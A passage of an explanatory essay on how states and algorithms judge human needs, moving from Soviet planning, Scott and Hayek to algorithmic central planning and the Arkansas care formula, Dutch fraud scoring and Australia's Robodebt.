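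The plan consisted of binding orders to every enterprise. Walford explains in *Needs Under Dictatorship*, a review of the book, that planners had no market from which to learn what people would buy, so factories kept making goods that nobody wanted. The system worked at all only because managers held hidden reserves and traded them with one another, sometimes illegally.

Fehér, Heller and Márkus also considered how this affected the people who depended on the plan. A flat, heating or a theatre ticket counted as something the state had provided and could take back, so someone whose flat was cold could ask for heating as a favour but could not claim it as a right. The party also expected people to keep expressing their approval. If a model had been trained on what Soviet citizens said about their housing, its data would have contained many expressions of gratitude and few complaints about problems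 such as damp.

The book's boldest claim is that the waste was deliberate. According to a passage quoted in Partisan Review (1985), the bureaucracy had to be inefficient in order "to defer the satisfaction of the population's needs". This is hard to test, because shortages look much the same whether officials intend them or don't know what people lack. Officials' ignorance would explain the hidden reserves and unwanted goods at least as well.

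### What officials leave out

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that even well-meaning officials simplify what they govern, because they can govern only what they can record. In his opening example, German foresters who counted only saleable timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree. The first crop did well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil healthy. Villagers also lost plants they had used for fodder and medicine, which the foresters' tables had never included.

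Scott called this making things "legible". *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) describes how states then changed society to fit their records. For example, they gave people surnames to tax them and redesigned the streets of Paris to make the city easier to control.

A housing office could do something similar with needs. Suppose it records how many people live in each household and how many rooms they have. When it moves a family from two crowded rooms to four rooms across the city, it counts one need fewer. But the grandmother who lived next door used to look after the children, and the office doesn't record that.

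Simplification also helps people. A health service that has no list of diabetics can't send them insulin, and a government that doesn't know people's ages can't pay pensions. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) makes the similar point that governments need welfare records to support people, but can also use them to exclude or punish people. Scott's examples are a reason to ask what a record omits, and whether the people it describes can correct it.

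### Hayek's knowledge problem

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that a planner could ever collect the right information. If one mind knew all the available resources and everyone's preferences, he writes, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of pure logic. But in a real economy, this knowledge exists only in scattered and often contradictory pieces held by different people.

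Much of the knowledge planners need concerns what Hayek called "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper may know that a steamer is about to leave half empty, and a manager may know that one of his machines is standing idle. Planners work with statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and by the time they have compiled them, the steamer has left. Hayek concluded that planners should leave decisions that depend on such knowledge to the person on the spot.

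That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought she could learn enough from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else, although hardly any of them know that the mine closed.

Hayek's argument includes knowledge of wants because he says that people pursue ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". The economist James Buchanan went further in *Order Defined in the Process of Its Emergence* (1982). He argued that people find out what they will choose by choosing, not by consulting a complete ranking they already have, so even an all-knowing planner could not look up their choices beforehand.

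Hayek's argument is about using resources well and does not show that markets meet needs. A price reflects what people will pay, which depends on what they have. A diabetic with no money adds nothing to the demand for insulin, however badly she needs it. Hayek accepted extensive social services, as long as they left competition in place.

### Can machine learning do the planner's work?

Socialist economists had an answer to Hayek before machine learning existed. In the 1960s Oskar Lange described the market as an old-fashioned computer for solving a very large set of equations, and suggested that an electronic one could do the same work without the social costs. Pałka (2020), in *Algorithmic Central Planning*, revives this idea and replies to four traditional objections:

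1. Planners cannot collect the information. Pałka answers that phones, online ratings and connected appliances already report what people do and like.
2. Nobody has a method for turning the information into a plan. Machine learning can find patterns in very large amounts of data, and can work with incomplete data.
3. The calculation is too big. Computers are far more powerful than they were, and thousands of them can share the work.
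4. A plan on paper does not move any goods. Delivery companies already track their vehicles, and drones and self-driving cars may do more of the work.

Pałka does not claim to have proved that planning would be more efficient than markets, only that economists should take the possibility seriously again.

His first reply answers much of Hayek's argument. Hayek was thinking of tables of national statistics, which blur the differences between ships. A tracking system can record the position and free space of every ship, minute by minute, without averaging. Large companies already use such data to plan their own deliveries.

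More data helps less when people have a reason to misreport. Suppose a planner has 10 units of heating fuel for two households and divides it in proportion to how urgently each says it needs heat, on a scale from 1 to 10. If they honestly answer 8 and 4, the first gets 6.7 units and the second 3.3. If the second household says 10 instead, it gets 5.6 and the first gets only 4.4. Both will soon learn to say 10, and the planner will then learn nothing from their answers. In a market, a household that wants more fuel has to give up something else to get it, which discourages exaggeration but favours whoever has more money. The planner could use thermometers instead of questions, although someone who knows that a colder flat gets more fuel may leave a window open before the reading.

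Knowledge of what matters to people is harder still to collect. Pałka writes that Google, Facebook and Amazon know more about individuals' preferences than the individuals do. The tests of digital twins on new subjects don't support this. Companies have different data, and more of it, but what someone buys or watches is a poor guide to what she would endorse.

Buchanan's argument would hold even if the data were perfect. If a woman forms her view of a job by doing it, no earlier record contains that view. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* makes a similar objection to a recent plan by Aaron Benanav, who does not want a computer to decide what people value. Under his plan, elected boards would invest according to several goals at once, such as care, free time and the environment, and a public database would show how these goals conflict. But people also develop values by using new technologies,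 the essay argues. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, and people are still working out through use what it means for teaching or friendship. The boards would therefore be applying values that were still changing as people used the technology.

The essay proposes that cities, cooperatives and other groups try out different systems and keep or abandon them. This resembles Hayek's preference for local decisions, although it comes from the left and does not rely on prices. A city may learn a lot from running five kinds of school chatbot, but the approach is weak for urgent needs such as clean water, which a city should not have to discover by experiment.

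Satisfying preferences is also different from meeting needs. Pałka acknowledges that the goal of efficiency is not in the data and that someone has to build it into the system. A planner told to satisfy as many preferences as possible might provide an excellent choice of films but leave a few people without dialysis. To prevent that, the designers would have to decide which needs come first and how much is enough, as Doyal and Gough tried to do with their thresholds.

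### Losing freedom to a plan that works

Hayek expected that planning would fail and that its failure would destroy freedom. People would become poor and angry, and a government that wanted to stay in power would have to silence them. Pałka's main worry is that planning might end freedom by succeeding.

He asks readers to imagine waking to a tune an algorithm has chosen. A drone brings exactly the breakfast they feel like eating. A car takes them to work that is challenging but not exhausting, and in the evening they meet a well-matched stranger at a film they enjoy. They can complain about anything, and the system improves. Now and then it offers them a choice, but their own choices turn out slightly worse, so after a while they stop choosing.

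Nobody in the story forces anyone to do anything. Pałka compares this to New Haven, Connecticut, which has lost almost all of its old houses. Each demolition made sense at the time because no single house seemed worth keeping, but the city lost something that nobody had decided to give up. Handing over one decision about food or clothes may also be sensible, but handing over all of them would leave people with no control over their lives. The planner could be a government, a company or a network of companies.

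A reader who struggles to pay the rent may find this future less alarming than Pałka does. People with little money already eat what they can afford and take the work they are offered, and the planner would at least feed them well. Pałka takes this point seriously and says that people will reasonably disagree about the trade. He also doubts that his story is the most likely future. It is a thought experiment that assumes far more predictive accuracy than any existing model has.

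He thinks the danger lies in who shapes people's preferences. A planner that can also influence what people want will find it easier to satisfy them, which is the problem Bob had with the conspiracy theories. Theories of need give another reason to object. Doyal and Gough count autonomy as a basic need, alongside health. If people lost the ability to make informed choices, the planner would have failed to meet one of their needs, even if they all gave it the top rating.

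### Part bureaucracy, part market

Algorithms already decide who gets a loan, which posts people see and whom a welfare office investigates, though no country uses one to run its whole economy. Farrell and Fourcade, a political scientist and a sociologist, call this use of algorithms "high-tech modernism" and describe it as a mixture of two older institutions. An algorithm puts people into categories and treats them accordingly, as a bureaucracy does, and it adjusts automatically as people respond, as a market does.

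The categories can be much finer than a government form allows. Farrell and Fourcade give the example of Netflix, which sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 groups and moves them between groups as they watch. This partly answers Scott, since such a system discards less information than an official who keeps paper files.

Deciding needs by model also makes the categories harder to fight. People who know how an institution has classified them can accept the label, dispute it or organise against it, and the institution may change the category in response. Farrell and Fourcade show how this became harder in American lending. Banks once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black. This was unjust, but anyone could see it on a map, and campaigners could demand that it stop. Lenders later replaced the map with a credit score for each person, and some now use signals as obscure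 as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Someone refused a loan because of their phone's battery level is unlikely to find out, and will not find many others to protest with.

Farrell and Fourcade also object to the idea that an algorithm's results simply express what people want. A company has chosen what the feed should maximise, even if nobody seems to be in charge because the feed responds to every click.

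Their account fits private platforms better than welfare offices, whose clients usually can't go elsewhere. Public bodies also have to give reasons and answer to courts, at least in principle. Three cases show how well these requirements have worked.

### Hours of care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of care they should get. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgement with a formula. A nurse still asked each person more than 200 questions, but a computer used some of the answers to place them in one of 23 groups, and the group largely determined their hours.

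*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, The Verge, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and had been receiving 56 hours of help a week. A formula cut this to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse could not explain the result or change it.

Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation revealed mistakes in the software. It did not handle diabetes properly, and it coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the formula. A lower court ruled against the state again in 2018 because the state had not properly told the public about the change beforehand. The state later adopted a different system.

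The courts ruled on procedure, not on how many hours of care anyone needed. Correcting the code would not have settled that either, because the formula grouped people who had used similar amounts of care in the past, and people may use more or less care than they need.

### Fraud scores in the Netherlands

For about 20 years, Dutch agencies have used data to look for welfare fraud. According to Zajko, a system in the mid-2000s compared a household's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there. A later one, SyRI, combined records from many government databases to identify people who might be committing fraud. McQuillan notes in *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI* that agencies used SyRI only in neighbourhoods with high poverty.

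In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed how the system calculated risk, so the court and the people affected could not check it, and nobody outside the government could say how often it was wrong.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to score about 30,000 people on benefits each year, and investigated some of those with the highest scores. Journalists from WIRED and Lighthouse Reports obtained the model for their investigation, *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' impressions of them. The journalists changed one detail at a time and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's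 score. Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that the system could be biased, and the city stopped using it that year.

These systems selected which recipients had to prove their need again, without measuring that need, and an investigation could lead to recipients losing their benefits. A single mother with poor Dutch is also likely to need benefits more than most, so the model may have cast suspicion on some of the people the benefits were supposed to help.

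### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme relied on a much simpler calculation. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. From 2015 the government compared these reports with annual income from tax records. When the two did not match and the person supplied no other evidence, the government divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

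Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 in earnings averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The calculation treats her as earning that amount even in fortnights when she earned nothing, so she receives a demand to repay benefits to which she was fully entitled. Hayek had warned that totals leave out the circumstances of time and place, and the error here came entirely from leaving out when she earned the money.

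When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023, a royal commission (a public inquiry with legal powers) concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Officials had the information to avoid this, because the people concerned had reported their earnings every fortnight. The scheme treated those reports as suspect and made people find old payslips to defend them. Zajko argues that welfare agencies were secretive, punitive and suspicious of the poor long before AI, and that new technology mostly repeats these problems. The three cases largely support him, since only Rotterdam is known to have used machine learning and the scheme that harmed the most people used simple division.

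### The case against predictive optimization

A more accurate model might have prevented some of these errors. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) argues that for one common kind of system, better accuracy would not be enough. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. Examples include predicting which defendants will commit another crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Arkansas's formula and Robodebt fall outside the definition, while Rotterdam's model comes close to it.

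They looked closely at eight systems and found that the same seven criticisms applied to all of them:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Knowing that a boy will probably fail at school does not show whether a tutor, a pair of glasses or a quieter home would help him.
- Systems predict what agencies can measure, which may differ from what they care about. Records of past fraud contain only the fraud that investigators found, and they found it where they looked.
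- The people in the training data may differ from the people the system is used on.
- Life outcomes are hard to predict, as the Fragile Families Challenge showed.
- Adjusting the algorithm can't remove all the differences in how it treats different groups, since some of them come from inequality outside it.
- People need a way to contest decisions, but proper appeals take staff and time, which uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save.
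- People change their behaviour once they know what the system rewards.

The first criticism matters most for needs. A prediction that someone is heading for serious harm is evidence that she needs something, but a model trained on what usually happens does not show what would happen if an agency stepped in. Researchers can sometimes find that out by running a trial, offering help to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing the two halves. A trial is slower and more expensive than training a model on old records.

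Wang, Kapoor and their colleagues want developers to show that a system does no harm before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to show that it does. They do not object to every government use of statistics.

### Human officials are inconsistent too

Defenders of algorithms reply that the alternative is a human official, and that officials are not very good at judging need either. Decisions about disability benefits in the United States provide strong evidence for this. The office assigns each application to an examiner more or less by chance, and Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, estimated that for about 23% of applicants, the result depended on which examiner they got.

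Officials can also be biased. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 American public offices, such as libraries and school districts. The offices answered 72% of emails signed with a typically white name, but the response rate was almost 4 percentage points lower for typically Black names. The senders asked only for information, so the gap may be wider when officials decide whether to give someone money.

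Algorithms can sometimes make better decisions than people. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York judges deciding which defendants to jail before trial. In a simulation, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. But the researchers had to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The task also suits prediction, because under the law the judge mainly has to decide whether the defendant will return to court. By contrast, when a nurse in Arkansas decides how much help a person should have, no later event shows whether she was right.

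So the reply succeeds against anyone who assumes that human judgement is fair, but it is weaker as a defence of the systems in these three cases. A mistake in a formula affects everyone with the same condition in the same way, whereas a harsh examiner affects only the people on her list, and a colleague may judge the next application differently. Officials can also notice things that nobody thought to put on the form. Dobbs's nurse could see that Dobbs was no better than the year before, and under the old system the nurse could have acted on it.

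Consistency also makes errors easier to prove. Nobody could have shown that hundreds of nurses were each slightly unfair to people with cerebral palsy, but once lawyers had access to the Arkansas formula, they could point to the error in the code. This works only if people can see how the agency reached its decision. In Arkansas that took a lawsuit, and in the Netherlands the government did not disclose SyRI's calculation even to the court.

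An agency could publish a simple formula and let officials depart from it if they write down why. Auditors could then check whether the exceptions went to people with unusual needs or to people the officials liked. Applicants would have something definite to appeal against, and an official with the power to make an exception. This arrangement would need more nurses than letting a computer decide, which is one reason a government short of money might prefer the computer.
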